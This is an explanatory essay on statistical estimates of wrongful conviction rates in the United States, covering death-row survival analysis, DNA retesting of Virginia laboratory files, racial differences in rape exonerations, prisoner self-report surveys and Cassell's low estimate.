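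In medicine, survival analysis usually tracks death, which treatment aims to prevent. In this study the event is exoneration, so "survival" means staying in prison. Removal from death row acts like a treatment that lowers the chance of being cleared, and the study focuses on the untreated group, the people who remain under threat of execution.

### The 4.1% figure

The method estimated from the real records a 4.1% chance of exoneration within 21.4 years of conviction, with a 95% interval of 2.8% to 5.2%. The Fleming–Harrington estimator gave virtually the same result.

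Only 216 of the 7,482 prisoners stayed on death row for more than 21.4 years. With so few left, a single exoneration at that point changes the estimate by about 0.4 percentage points. In *Study*, an ABA Journal news report on the paper, the statistician John Grego recommends accounting for the margin of error by giving the rate as between 2.8% and 5.2%. Theodore Holford, a biostatistician at Yale, thought the method seemed a reasonable way to look at the data.

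The earlier 2.3% is the share of old death sentences that actually ended in exoneration. The 4.1% is an estimate of the share that would have done so if nobody had left death row for any other reason. Applied to all 7,482 sentences, it implies about 307 innocent people, compared with 117 exonerations by the end of 2004. The detection probability was therefore at most about 38%, even in the most closely examined group of convictions in the country. When the study came out, the Death Penalty Information Center quoted a statement in which Gross estimated that courts had sentenced more than 200 other innocent people to death since 1973. Richard Dieter, the Center's director at the time, told Newsweek in *How many are sentenced to death in the United States* that he was a little surprised the rate was so high.

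The study's records stop at the end of 2004, and Gross restated the 4.1% in 2017 without recalculating it when he defended it. Since then the Center's list has grown to 202 people. A new calculation would follow the 3,449 prisoners who were still on death row in 2004 for two more decades. This would help most with follow-up beyond 20 years, where the original data are thinnest.

### Who leaves death row early

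Independent censoring is plausible for some of the people who drop out of the records. Whether the study ended 3 or 20 years after a conviction has little to do with guilt. The team thought the same was true of suicide and natural death, but not of execution or resentencing.

Executed prisoners are probably less likely to be innocent than those still on death row, because courts and lawyers examine a case most closely as the execution date approaches. Resentenced prisoners are probably more likely to be innocent, because judges and governors who doubt a prisoner's guilt can remove the death sentence without deciding whether he did it. Gross and O'Brien report an example from a former Supreme Court clerk, who worried that a prisoner awaiting execution might be innocent. A more conservative colleague read the trial record and agreed. The two found an unrelated legal ground for sending the case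 back to a lower court, and the justices followed their recommendation. The official record would not show that doubts about guilt were the reason.

These two departures from independence push the estimate in opposite directions, but far more prisoners had been resentenced without exoneration (2,675) than executed (943). To test the effect, Gross and colleagues estimated how people would have left death row within 21.4 years of being sentenced to death: 2.2% through exoneration while under threat of execution, 23.8% through execution and 48.3% through resentencing. The 2.2% figure rests on the assumption that nobody executed or resentenced would ever have been exonerated. It is close to the earlier 2.3%, as expected, because both measure exonerations that actually happened.

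They then supposed that the executed prisoners would have had no chance of exoneration if they had stayed, and that the resentenced ones would have had twice the population average of 2.2%. This gives

2.2% + 0 × 23.8% + 2 × 2.2% × 48.3% = 4.4%.

The rounded inputs give 4.3%, and rounding alone could explain the difference. With a multiplier of 1.77 instead of 2, the result is 4.1%, the same as the Kaplan–Meier estimate. The team thought a multiplier of 2 was reasonable and concluded that 4.1% was a conservative estimate.

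"Twice the average" is a milder assumption than it sounds, because the 2.2% average counts every resentenced prisoner as having no chance of exoneration. Among the 51.7% of prisoners whom courts did not resentence, the exoneration rate was 2.2/51.7, or about 4.3%. Doubling the average gives resentenced prisoners a 4.4% chance, so a multiplier of 2 assumes they were about as likely to be cleared as everyone else. A multiplier of 1 would make them about half as likely and lower the estimate to 3.3%.

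A sceptic could argue for the lower multiplier. When a judge overturns a conviction and the new evidence of innocence is strong, the case may end in exoneration, so prisoners resentenced to life may be the ones with weaker claims of innocence. The study supports the opposite view with anecdotes. These are persuasive about how judges behave, but they don't measure how many resentenced prisoners are innocent. The range from 3.3% to 4.4% fairly shows how much the estimate depends on the multiplier.

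The 4.1% estimate covers people sentenced to death, not people executed. If 4.1% of executed people were innocent, more than 50 innocent people would have been executed in the previous 35 years, and the researchers did not believe this had happened. They did think it almost certain that several of the 1,320 people executed since 1977 were innocent. Scientific American's *Many Prisoners on Death Row are Wrongfully Convicted* blurs this distinction by reporting that at least 340 people "would have been put to death unjustly". About 340 is 4.1% of everyone sentenced to death since 1973, most of whom were never executed.

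### Guilty exonerees and innocent prisoners nobody cleared

The estimate also depends on treating exoneration as a stand-in for innocence. Dudley Sharp, a supporter of the death penalty, criticizes this assumption in his blog post *The 4.1% "Innocent" on Death Row*, where he calls the Center's list misleading. In *Overstating America's Wrongful Conviction Rate?*, the law professor Paul Cassell (2018) argues more carefully that the National Registry of Exonerations defines exoneration so broadly that it includes many people who are very probably guilty. He considers the Center's list similarly flawed.

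Gross and colleagues had anticipated the objection. They expected few guilty exonerees, because US law makes it hard for a convicted person to get anyone to reconsider guilt. They knew of one, who had since been reclassified on the list. This was evidently Timothy Hennis, the soldier whom a court-martial convicted after a state jury had acquitted him. In their simulations, the estimate would fall to 3.7% if 10% of the exonerated were guilty, and to 3.3% if 20% were. The estimate falls linearly, so about three-quarters of the exonerated would have to be guilty to bring it down to 1%, which would still be far above the 0.027% error rate that Justice Antonin Scalia once gave for US criminal convictions.

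Errors in the other direction raise the rate. The study assumes that every innocent prisoner who stays under threat for 21.4 years gets a legal campaign and that every campaign succeeds. Neither can be literally true. Both kinds of error fit into one equation. Let *E* be the estimated chance of exoneration, *g* the share of exonerated people who are guilty, and *x* the share of innocent people among those still on death row after 21.4 years. Then

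false conviction rate = *E*(1 − *g*) + (1 − *E*)*x*.

With *E* at 4.1% and *g* at 20%, the rate returns to 4.1% if *x* is about 0.9%, or two innocent people among the 216. If half of the exonerated were guilty, five innocent people among the 216 would bring the rate back to 4.1%. These numbers are small because the method treats the 216 as representative of everyone who would have stayed that long, so each of them stands for about 33 people sentenced to death. The claim that 4.1% is a minimum is therefore fairly robust against Cassell's complaint, provided the long-staying prisoners are typical. But if none of the 216 are innocent, any guilty exoneree makes 4.1% too high.

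Gross and O'Brien point out that the count also leaves out several people who had strong new evidence of innocence but got out of prison by pleading guilty to a lesser charge.

A reviewer of the 2014 study proposed dropping the assumption that every innocent prisoner gets a campaign for exoneration. In the reviewer's model, only some prisoners get the chance to be exonerated, and the false conviction rate is calculated by assuming that innocence doesn't affect who leaves death row. The team thought this would be a valuable check but said it needed more complete data than they had. Their own account of resentencing also calls into question the assumption that innocence doesn't affect who leaves.

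### Which death sentences were false

An error rate of 4.1% among death sentences doesn't show which "guilty" labels are wrong. To look for patterns, Gross and O'Brien compared 105 people exonerated after a death sentence with a random sample of 137 of the 885 people executed by the end of 2003. They chose executed prisoners because courts had finished examining their cases and this group probably included fewer innocent people than the rest of death row.

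Among the exonerated, 61% were not white, compared with 50% of the executed. Non-white defendants convicted of killing white victims made up 40% of the exonerated and 27% of the executed. Differences this large could arise by chance about 7 or 8 times in 100, and the two researchers were not confident that the differences had a real cause.

The difference in mental illness was much clearer statistically. Case records described 22% of the executed prisoners as mentally ill and only 8% of the exonerated. This gap probably reflects when lawyers collected evidence rather than who was mentally ill. The Constitution forbids the execution of a prisoner who is insane at the time, so lawyers search for evidence of mental illness as an execution approaches. An exonerated prisoner may never have got close enough to execution for anyone to look. A model trained on the same records to recognise false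 convictions could learn to use mental illness as a sign of guilt.

Texas carried out 37% of the executions in the comparison but had 7% of the exonerations, while Illinois had 1% of the executions and 16% of the exonerations. As with Philadelphia's exonerations, the counts can't show whether Illinois courts made more mistakes or people there looked harder for them.

### Capital murder and other crimes

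The 4.1% estimate applies only to people sentenced to death, not to everyone convicted of a murder that could carry the death penalty. Fewer than half of that larger group are sentenced to death: 49% in a study of Missouri, 31% in New Jersey and 29% in Philadelphia. Interviews with jurors suggest that lingering doubt about guilt is the strongest available predictor of a life sentence. Gross and colleagues infer that the false conviction rate must be higher among capital defendants who receive life sentences than among those sentenced to death. The inference is sound if jurors doubt the guilt of innocent defendants more often than that of guilty ones, which seems likely, but the interviews could not test this.

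The authors warned against applying the figure to any broader class of crime. Police and prosecutors often pursue a murder with weak evidence when they would have dropped a burglary, and this may produce more false convictions. The authors had no data to test this idea, but an earlier calculation by Gross and O'Brien gives it some support. If prison sentences had led to exoneration as often as death sentences did, there would have been about 87,000 exonerations outside death row from 1989 to 2003. The most comprehensive count at the time found 266. Gross and O'Brien doubted that better review alone explained the gap.

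Cassell uses similar reasoning to argue that rates from capital cases greatly overstate the risk in other cases. He mainly criticizes Michael Risinger's 3.3% estimate for rape-murders, which is based on DNA exonerations, but he cites the 4.1% estimate as a comparable figure for capital cases. Aggravated assault accounts for nearly three-quarters of US arrests for violent crime, and the victim can often name the attacker at once. In manslaughter cases, the defendant often admits the killing and argues about provocation, so the court can't have convicted the wrong person. These are good reasons not to expect a 4% rate of mistaken identity in every kind of case.

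Cassell also cites the 210-to-1 gap in exoneration rates between death sentences and robbery, and says that a general estimate would have to fall dramatically if the gap reflected real error rates. He accepts that much of the gap probably comes from differences in detection. An innocent person convicted of robbery won't be exonerated if nobody reopens the case, so we can't tell from exonerations alone how much of the gap comes from differences in error rates. Gross draws a loose conclusion in the other direction. Given a 4% rate for death sentences, he finds it hard to believe that the rate of false convictions in lesser cases is only a fraction of a percent. This is a judgment about plausibility, and the survival estimate can't be used to check it because it includes no robbery cases.

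## DNA tests on stored evidence from old convictions

The survival estimate counts only innocent prisoners whose lawyers found new evidence and persuaded a court. In DNA retesting, researchers can instead start from the stored evidence for a defined set of convictions, such as every rape conviction in one state over 15 years for which a laboratory still holds samples. They test the samples with methods that did not exist at the time of the trials and count the convicted people whom the results exclude, meaning that the DNA in the sample cannot be theirs.

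DNA testing comes closer than any other method to an outside check on a verdict. Courts convict on confessions and on the word of eyewitnesses, informants and police officers, and a reviewer who rereads the same testimony can repeat the original mistake. A DNA profile doesn't depend on this evidence. Laboratories count how many times short patterns of DNA repeat at certain places on the molecule, and a full set of these counts leaves little doubt about whose DNA it is. If researchers test everyone's samples, not only those of people who claim innocence, they also learn how many verdicts the DNA supports, a number they can't get from exoneration registries.

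DNA testing helps only when the culprit left cells behind and the culprit's identity is in dispute. Rapes by strangers usually meet both conditions. When the accused man knew the victim, he often admits to sex and says that she consented, so a DNA match only confirms what he has admitted. A man who robs a shop at gunpoint may leave no DNA at all. The Innocence Project, a legal non-profit that specialises in DNA cases, counted over 375 people cleared by DNA in the United States as of January 2020 (*Research Resources*). Of these, 97% had been convicted of sexual assault, murder or both. DNA accounted for only about 15% of all exonerations.

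### What an exclusion proves

An exclusion alone proves only that the DNA in the sample came from someone else. Whether it also shows that the convicted person is innocent depends on how that DNA got there.

Suppose a stranger rapes a woman who has had no recent partner, and a hospital takes swabs that night. If the sperm on the swabs isn't the convicted man's, he is almost certainly innocent. But if she had sex with her boyfriend the day before, the sperm may be the boyfriend's, and the rapist may have left none. A laboratory can check this if it has a sample from the boyfriend, which an old file may not contain. If two men attacked her, sperm from one doesn't clear the other. A stain on her coat may not come from the attack, since it could be weeks older.

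Contamination can also produce misleading results. Someone who handles a swab may leave skin cells on it, and a profile from those cells would exclude every suspect, guilty or not. For sexual assault samples, laboratories can reduce this risk by separating sperm from other cells before testing.

A match needs the same care, because a man's DNA in a house he often visited is weak evidence that he killed its owner. Researchers have to read the rest of the case before they count an exclusion as a false conviction, and they can disagree about what the rest shows.

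### Risinger's estimate for capital rape-murders

In *Innocents Convicted* (2007), the law professor D. Michael Risinger used existing DNA exonerations to estimate the false conviction rate among people sentenced to death between 1982 and 1989 for murders that included rape. His numerator was the 11 people in this group whom DNA had cleared by February 2006. He estimated the denominator from a sample of 406 of the 2,235 death sentences from those years. In the sample, 21.45% were for rape-murder, which implies about 479 such sentences in all.

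Risinger then corrected for missing samples. DNA cannot clear an innocent man if the police have thrown away the evidence, so including cases without usable DNA in the denominator would understate the error rate. He expected 67% of the cases to yield usable DNA, which leaves about 321. Eleven out of 321 is 3.4%, close to the 3.3% he published. He treated 3.3% as a minimum and gave about 5% as the likely maximum, though he was less sure of the maximum.

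Like the 2.3% estimate for old death sentences, the 3.3% estimate misses innocent people who had not been cleared when the study ended. Gross and colleagues also note that it rests on few cases. With 11 exonerations, chance alone could have produced 3.4% if the true rate were anywhere from roughly 2% to 6%. The correction for missing samples also assumes that usable DNA survived equally often in the cases of innocent and guilty people.

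The 4.1% survival estimate for all death sentences falls within Risinger's range of 3.3% to 5%. This agreement gives only limited support to either estimate, because most of his 11 exonerees are probably also among the 117 exonerations used to calculate the survival estimate.

### Virginia's laboratory files

Mary Jane Burton analysed blood and other body fluids for Virginia's state laboratory from 1973 to 1987. She attached cotton swab heads and small clippings of cloth to the worksheets in her case files, and her colleagues recalled that she showed them to juries when she testified. The laboratory returned the rest of the evidence to the local authorities, and almost none of it survives.

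In 2001 Virginia passed a law that let convicted people have old evidence tested. In one prisoner's file from a 1982 case, laboratory staff found clippings of evidence saved by Mary Jane Burton, a state lab analyst. Tests on the clippings cleared the prisoner, and the governor later pardoned him. Tests on evidence from other files cleared more people, and the governor eventually ordered a review of every conviction where untested DNA might exist.

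Burton's own tests could not identify anyone. In most cases she or a colleague had only screened the samples and determined the ABO blood group. About 45% of people have type O and 41% have type A, so an innocent suspect had a good chance of sharing the culprit's type, and a match could make the case against him look stronger.

Roman, Walsh and colleagues (2012) analysed the DNA results for the Urban Institute, a Washington research organisation, in *Post-Conviction DNA Testing and Wrongful Conviction*. Laboratory staff had searched more than 534,000 case files and found about 3,000 with samples. Of these, 2,100 had a known suspect, 740 had ended in a felony conviction, and 634 of those convictions were for sexual assault or homicide. Some cases had several defendants, so the study covered 715 convictions. A private laboratory ran the tests between 2009 and 2011.

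The order to test did not depend on whether the convicted person claimed innocence. Arizona, the other state in the same federal programme, told eligible prisoners they could ask for a test. A programme like Arizona's can find some innocent people, but it can't show how common they are among prisoners who never ask.

Staff told Roman and colleagues that the laboratory divided cases evenly among its analysts, without giving any one of them the hardest. If so, Burton's cases should resemble other serious cases in Virginia where the police had collected biological evidence. But if she attached samples more often when she expected to testify, her files would overrepresent contested cases, and perhaps false convictions.

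Nearly two-thirds of the convictions gave no usable result. Some files lacked a sample from the convicted person for comparison, and other samples had too little DNA for a profile or none at all. The earlier blood tests had probably used some of it up. The researchers sorted the 715 convictions as follows, counting any murder that involved a sexual assault in the first column:

| DNA result | Sexual assault | Other homicide | All |
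|---|---|---|---|
| No usable result | 195 | 270 | 465 |
| Strengthens the case against the convicted person | 187 | 7 | 194 |
| Excludes them, but doesn't support exoneration | 7 | 11 | 18 |
| Excludes them and supports exoneration | 33 | 5 | 38 |
| Total | 422 | 293 | 715 |

For the 56 people whom the DNA excluded, the researchers had to judge whether the exclusion mattered. They had little information beyond the laboratory's files, so they assumed that the tested item was relevant to the crime unless the file suggested otherwise. That assumption could be wrong if, in their example, a stain on clothing later turned out to be unrelated to the assault. The US Justice Department's research agency, which funded the work, noted in its summary that the study did not examine eyewitness identifications or how each person came to be convicted (NIJ 2012).

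Roman and colleagues considered every way of calculating a false conviction rate from their data unsatisfactory, and instead reported how often a DNA exclusion supported exoneration. It did so in 5.3% of all 715 convictions, 7.8% of the 422 for sexual assault, and 14.5% of the 227 sexual assault convictions with a usable result. They did not describe the 38 people whose exclusions supported exoneration as wrongly convicted.

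The 7.8% and 14.5% figures differ only in whether the denominator includes the 195 sexual assault convictions without a usable result. The 7.8% comes from dividing by all 422 convictions, which gives the false conviction rate only if all 195 of those people were guilty. The 14.5% comes from dividing by the 227 with usable results, which gives the rate only if false convictions were equally common among the 195. Neither assumption is certain, but the first is very hard to believe because a degraded sample is not evidence of guilt.

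Only 23 of the 293 other homicides gave a usable result, which is too few to estimate a rate. Five of those 23 results supported exoneration, or 22%, but two fewer or two more would have made it 13% or 30%.

### Checking the results against court records

Walsh, Hussemann and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the Prevalence of Wrongful Conviction*, sought the original records from 56 Virginia courthouses to fill in the missing context. They visited 31, 18 mailed copies, and seven no longer had the files. Five researchers separately read each case in which the DNA had excluded the convicted person and new information had turned up, then agreed on a classification. The team stopped counting a case as supporting exoneration if the records offered a probable explanation other than innocence for the absence of the convicted person's DNA.

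In one case, a man's co-defendant had pleaded guilty and testified that they had both taken part in a rape. The man had confessed to attempted rape, and a urologist had testified that he might have been impotent at the time. The team downgraded his case because these facts could explain why he had left no DNA. The team still counted the case of another man, who had pleaded guilty to statutory rape. The records showed that he had first denied any contact with the victim, and that she had been unsure when she picked him out of a line-up.

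The study's text gives 14 downgraded cases, but its table and its count of the remaining cases both imply 12. Nine of the downgraded cases were sexual assault convictions, which reduced the 33 to 24. Walsh and colleagues then added five people whom DNA from similar files had cleared before the main programme began. Judging by the table, all five had been convicted in sexual assault cases. This made 29 out of 231 sexual assault convictions with a usable result, or 12.6%.

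The researchers also adjusted for the fact that some kinds of case had produced few usable results. Samples less than 40 years old had worked more often than older ones, and samples from rape cases more often than those from murders. The researchers gave more weight to tested cases of the underrepresented kinds, so that the 231 together resembled all 430 sexual assault convictions in the revised data. This lowered the rate to 11.6%. The adjustment can correct only for sample age and type of offence, not for any other difference between cases with and without usable DNA.

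| Source | Convictions in the denominator | Supporting exoneration | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman and colleagues | All 715 | 38 | 5.3% |
| Roman and colleagues | 422 for sexual assault | 33 | 7.8% |
| Roman and colleagues | 227 of those with a usable result | 33 | 14.5% |
| Walsh and colleagues | 231 for sexual assault with a usable result | 29 | 12.6% |
| Walsh and colleagues | The same 231, weighted to resemble all 430 | 29 | 11.6% |

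The court records lowered the estimated rate of false convictions. With the same kind of denominator, the rate fell from 14.5% to 12.6%, and it would have fallen to 10.6% without the five added exonerations. Dividing the 29 by all 430 sexual assault convictions gives 6.7%, compared with 7.8% before. Walsh and colleagues summarise the earlier result as 5% or 8%, so a reader could easily conclude that the records had revealed more false convictions.

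Adding the five is reasonable if the data aren't missing other files in which early DNA tests supported the verdict. Walsh and colleagues found no sign of such files. If there were some, the 12.6% is too high.

The team called its estimates an upper bound because some of the 29 may be guilty. Of the 31 cases of all kinds that still counted, only 11 had new information that bore on the DNA result and favoured keeping them. Another eight had court records with nothing relevant in them, seven had no records, and the last five were the added exonerations. Where the review found relevant information, it downgraded 12 cases out of 23. If the 15 cases without relevant records had been downgraded at about the same rate, the rate for sexual assault would be about 9%.

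A downgrade doesn't show that the person was guilty. The confession and the co-defendant's testimony in the impotence case are the kind of evidence that DNA testing is supposed to check. According to the Innocence Project, about a quarter of the people cleared by DNA had confessed. Because the review considers this evidence again, it removes some guilty people from the count and perhaps some innocent ones. The count also leaves out any man whose DNA matched because he had consensual sex with his accuser. His test result strengthens the case against him even if no rape took place, so 12.6% can be an upper bound only for convictions of the wrong person.

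It is also uncertain how far the Virginia rates apply elsewhere. Walsh and colleagues compared felony records from 1985 and found that Virginia had dismissed 33% of cases, compared with an average of 16% across the states they examined. They reported no significant difference in the proportion of cases that went forward and cautiously suggested that the results might extend to other states. Dismissal rates are a weak test of this because they cover every kind of felony and don't show whether prosecutors dropped the cases of innocent people.

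The crimes all date from before DNA testing, and a laboratory today would probably test the same swabs before trial. A rate near 10% is therefore mainly evidence of how often courts were wrong when sexual assault cases depended on witnesses, confessions and blood groups, and a poor estimate for recent rape convictions. Recent cases without biological evidence still depend on witnesses and confessions, but the Virginia data can't show how often those verdicts are wrong.

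### Race and false convictions for rape

It may be possible to find out whether false convictions are more common in one group than another without knowing how many there are. Bjerk and Helland (2019), in *What Can DNA Exonerations Tell Us About Racial Differences in Wrongful Conviction*, tried to do this for Black and white people convicted of rape and murder. They counted only cases in which a court convicted the wrong person, because DNA tests can't detect a conviction for a crime that never happened.

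For each race, state and year of conviction, the expected number of DNA exonerations is

*E*[*e*] = *p* × *π* × *C*,

where *C* is the number of convictions, *π* the false conviction rate and *p* the detection probability, here the chance that DNA clears an innocent convict. The data show exonerations and convictions but only the product of *p* and *π*. As with the counts from Texas and Illinois, more exonerations could mean more false convictions or better detection. The comparison therefore depends on an assumption about how *p* differs by race.

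The simplest assumption is that innocent Black and white people convicted in the same state and year are equally likely to be cleared by DNA. Bjerk and Helland consider this a reasonable starting point because a DNA exoneration depends heavily on whether the police collected a sample and whether it survived. Neither seems likely to depend on the prisoner's race, especially for convictions before laboratories used DNA testing.

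The study used exonerations from the National Registry of Exonerations and convictions from records of admissions to state prisons. Its main analysis covered people convicted from 1983 to 1997, which left time for most exonerations to happen, and excluded states with no DNA exonerations for the crime in question. It used a negative binomial regression, a standard method for counts that are often zero, and allowed for differences between states and between years.

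DNA exonerations per rape conviction were 2.74 times as common among Black convicts as among white ones. If innocent Black and white convicts are equally likely to be cleared, the false conviction rate is also 2.74 times as high for Black convicts. If innocent Black convicts are 25% more likely to be cleared, the ratio falls to 2.74/1.25, or about 2.2. The difference stops being statistically significant once they are 50% more likely to be cleared, and it disappears if they are 2.74 times as likely. The estimate was much the same in southern and other states, and it remained when the economists left out states where they had filled in many missing conviction counts.

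For murder, Black convicts had somewhat fewer DNA exonerations per conviction, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The assumption that DNA is equally likely to exonerate innocent Black and white convicts is also weaker for murder. DNA is far more likely to clear someone in a rape-murder than in a drive-by shooting, and innocent Black and white people may tend to be convicted of different kinds of murder. In the published article, Bjerk and Helland (2020) still describe the evidence on murder as much more limited than the evidence on rape.

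They had no direct evidence on whether detection differs by race, so they looked at how long exonerations took. If the process favoured innocent Black prisoners, it should clear them sooner than innocent white prisoners. Black rape exonerees waited slightly longer than white ones, though the difference was not statistically significant, and Black murder exonerees waited over two years longer. These waits give no sign that the process favours Black prisoners.

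The waiting times can't rule out a bias from differences in sentence length, however. The economists point out that innocent Black convicts may receive longer sentences, in which case more white convicts would leave prison before anyone could clear them. Longer sentences would raise the share of innocent Black convicts whom DNA clears, but they would also lengthen the average wait by adding exonerations many years after conviction. A longer wait is therefore compatible with a higher chance of detection. The bias would have to be large to explain the whole of the 2.74.

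The method gives only a ratio, so it can't show how many rape convictions are false. It also can't separate Hispanic from non-Hispanic people, because the prison records are unreliable on this point. But if the ratio is even roughly right, the "guilty" labels in American rape cases from those years contain instance-dependent noise. For example, if 2% of the labels were wrong for white defendants (an invented figure), a ratio of 2.74 would make about 5.5% wrong for Black defendants.

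## Prisoner surveys and estimates for convictions of every kind

Most people convicted of felonies in the United States are not on death row and have no stored DNA evidence that could clear them. A man serving three years for burglary may have nobody investigating his case. Estimates of how often courts wrongly convict people like him range from about 0.03% to 6%. Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers account for wrongful convictions that were never discovered.

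### Scalia's 0.027%

In *Kansas v. Marsh* (2006), a US Supreme Court case on the death penalty, Justice Antonin Scalia cited an error rate of 0.027% for felony convictions. He took it from a New York Times article by Joshua Marquis, an Oregon prosecutor. Marquis began with the roughly 340 exonerations that Gross and others had counted for 1989 to 2003. He raised the number to 4,000 to allow for innocent people nobody had found, then divided by the 15 million felony convictions from the same years.

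Without the allowance, the ratio is 340 in 15 million, or 0.0023%. As in Bjerk and Helland's formula for DNA exonerations, this is the false conviction rate multiplied by the detection probability, so it equals the false conviction rate only if every false conviction ends in exoneration. Marquis's 4,000 amounts to a guess that 8.5% of them do. The same 340 exonerations fit other guesses equally well:

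| Detection probability | False convictions, 1989–2003 | False conviction rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5% | 4,000 | 0.027% |
| 1% | 34,000 | 0.23% |
| 0.1% | 340,000 | 2.3% |

A detection probability of 8.5% is probably much too high for ordinary felonies. Even among death sentences it was at most about 38%, and exonerations per conviction were 210 times as common for death sentences as for robbery. If the share of innocent people among those convicted of robbery were a tenth of the share among those sentenced to death, fewer than 2% of the innocent people convicted of robbery would have been exonerated.

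The numerator also depends on which list of cases is used. Zalman and Norris (2021) point out in *Measuring Innocence* that the National Registry of Exonerations held 2,768 cases in April 2021, while a less carefully vetted list held 5,253 for 1989 to 2020. A ratio based on the second list would be nearly twice as high, even though the courts' actual errors would be the same.

### Asking officials and prisoners

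Criminologists once had a similar problem with crimes that nobody reported to the police, and they dealt with it partly by surveying people about crimes they had committed or suffered. Surveys about false convictions started with officials. In the 1980s a team led by Arye Rattner and Ronald Huff asked state attorneys general, and police, prosecutors, judges and defence lawyers in Ohio, how often courts convicted the innocent. Some answered never and others 6–10%, and the team settled on an estimate of 0.5%.

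Later surveys of officials put the rate of wrongful convictions at 1–3%. In one, described in the Death Penalty Information Center's *Studies*, researchers asked Michigan officials about convictions in their own jurisdiction and elsewhere. But prosecutors can drop a case when they know the defendant is innocent, so the false convictions that remain are mostly ones they didn't notice. Gross and O'Brien dismissed this kind of estimate as "just collective guess work."

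A prisoner usually knows whether he committed the crime. In 1980 researchers at RAND, a research organisation, reported that 13% of the California prisoners they surveyed admitted to none of 11 common crimes. Counting only prisoners who denied all involvement in any crime lowered this to 6%, and the researchers thought even that group included liars as well as innocent people. Tony Poveda's *Estimating Wrongful Convictions* (2001) put the share of wrongful convictions at about 15% using a second RAND survey, but at 1.0–1.4% for murder using New York's official records of prisoners released by court order. Only about half to four-fifths of the prisoners approached answered the RAND surveys, depending on the state. If innocent prisoners were more willing to answer than guilty ones, the results were too high.

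Loeffler, Hyatt and Ridgeway (2018), in *Measuring Self-Reported Wrongful Convictions Among Prisoners*, tried to fix these weaknesses. For five months from November 2015, they gave a questionnaire to every man arriving at Pennsylvania's main prison reception centre. The men filled it in on their first day, in groups of about 36, and a moderator explained that the researchers were independent of the prison system. The forms were anonymous, and each man sealed his in an envelope whether or not he had completed it. Of 2,846 men, 2,678 (94%) answered at least part of the questionnaire.

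About 30% said that a court had wrongfully convicted them. Prisoners often use the phrase for an unfair trial or an exaggerated charge, so the men were also asked why they said it. Only 8.2% of all the men chose the answer "I didn't do any of the things they convicted me of." Another 8.8% said they had done only some of it, and about 4% admitted the crime but complained of an unfair trial or a weak case.

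### Testing for false claims

The researchers couldn't check any man's claim without giving up his anonymity, but they could examine the men's answers about earlier convictions. If a man's chance of false conviction were 30% every time, which is implausibly high, the chance that all five of his convictions were false would be 0.3 to the fifth power, or about 0.24%. In the survey, 5 of the 165 men with five earlier convictions (3%) reported that none of the five was correct. Bad luck is unlikely to explain so many, so a few men probably deny every conviction they get.

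Loeffler and colleagues estimated the size of this group with a binomial mixture model. If a man has *m* earlier convictions and calls each one correct with probability *p*, the chance that he calls exactly *x* of them correct is

(*m* choose *x*) *p*^*x* (1 − *p*)^(*m* − *x*).

The model lets *p* differ from man to man and finds the spread of values that makes the actual answers most likely. In the best fit, 56% of the men would call every conviction correct, 42% would have about a 70% chance of calling each one correct, and 2% would call none correct however many they had. Subtracting the 2% from the 8.2% leaves 6.2%, the survey's main estimate.

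This correction removes only habitual deniers. A man who admits two old burglaries but lies about a recent assault is not removed. The 2% estimate also comes from 1,618 men with earlier convictions, and the researchers had to assume that it holds for men without any. Its 95% interval is 0.1% to 3.2%.

Two of the survey's own questions gave conflicting results, which raises a further doubt. Besides answering the question about wrongful conviction, the men ticked the crimes in their latest conviction and then the ones they had really committed. Of the 197 men whose explanation amounted to a claim of complete innocence, 78 did not count as innocent by the ticked list. Another 160 counted as innocent by the list but not by their explanation. If only the 119 men who were consistent on both count, the share is 4.8% of the 2,504 who answered. If either answer is enough, it is 14.3%. Some men probably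 misread one of the questions. The choice of question affects the estimate more than the 2-point correction for false claims does.

### Differences between crimes

Claims of innocence were least common for drunk driving, at about 2%, and most common for rape, at about 40%. Theft was near the bottom, while murder and other sexual assaults were near the top. After the correction, the estimates for drunk driving and theft fell to zero, and the estimate for rape didn't change.

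The 40% figure for rape is especially uncertain because it is based on fewer than 50 men who named rape as their crime. They were 1.8% of those surveyed, but the share in prison records was 3.1%. Some men convicted of rape must have skipped the question, named another crime or classified theirs differently, and including them might have changed the 40% a lot.

Many of the men who denied rape probably admitted sex and said that the woman had consented. Virginia's DNA-based rate of about 12% leaves out such cases, so it can't be compared with the 40%. Loeffler and colleagues count these men as claiming factual innocence, because no rape took place if the woman consented. A man may also claim innocence because he sincerely but wrongly believes that the woman consented.

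Self-reports can err in either direction. A guilty man may deny his crime out of shame, habit or fear that the prison might read the form. An innocent man who has just pleaded guilty may stick to his plea because he doesn't trust the promise of anonymity. A man who was drunk at the time may accept the police account of a fight he can't remember. Loeffler and colleagues treat their figure as an upper bound, which is reasonable if guilty men who deny their crimes outnumber innocent men who admit to one. The survey left out women. It also left out people sentenced to county jail or probation, so it can't show how often courts convict innocent people of minor offences.

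### Cassell's low estimate

Cassell estimates that only about 0.031% of US convictions for violent crime are false, close to Scalia's figure. He gets there by multiplying several estimates, a method he takes from Ronald Allen and Larry Laudan. His inputs are:

1. The error rate at trial. Cassell starts from 5%, Risinger's likely maximum for capital rape-murders in the 1980s. He subtracts Risinger's 3.3%, which came from DNA exonerations, because police would now test the DNA before trial. He then rounds the remaining 1.7% up to 2%.
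2. The kind of case. A court can convict the wrong person only if the culprit's identity is in doubt. Strangers commit about 21% of homicides and 39% of violent crimes, and Cassell allows for doubt in 25% of cases. This cuts the trial error rate to 0.5%.
3. The ratio of false pleas to false trial verdicts. About 17% of the people in the National Registry of Exonerations had pleaded guilty. Cassell raises this to 20%, or one false plea for every four false verdicts at trial.
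4. The share of convictions that come from trials, which he puts at 5%.

Of 10,000 convictions, 500 would come from trials, and a 0.5% error rate would make 2.5 of those false. Adding a quarter as many for guilty pleas brings the total to 3.1, or 0.031%. Because the inputs are rough, Cassell gives a range from half to double that, 0.016% to 0.062%. Allen and Laudan had used the same method with a 5% error rate at trial and a 16% share of trials, and got 0.84%.

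The subtraction in the first step is sound for rape-murders, but Cassell applies the result to all violent crime. Robbers and people who punch someone in a bar often leave no DNA, so better testing can't have removed most of the errors in those cases. If Cassell had kept the 5%, his final estimate would have been 0.078%.

The second step assumes that courts hardly ever convict an innocent person whom the victim knows. But an accuser can invent an assault by a former partner, and Cassell notes that Gross found perjury or false accusation to be the leading cause of false convictions. Cassell also leaves out disputes over consent and self-defence because he treats them as matters of legal rather than factual innocence. But his definition of a false conviction includes convictions for crimes that never happened, and whether a woman consented is as much a question of fact as who attacked her,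 so a man convicted of rape after consensual sex should count.

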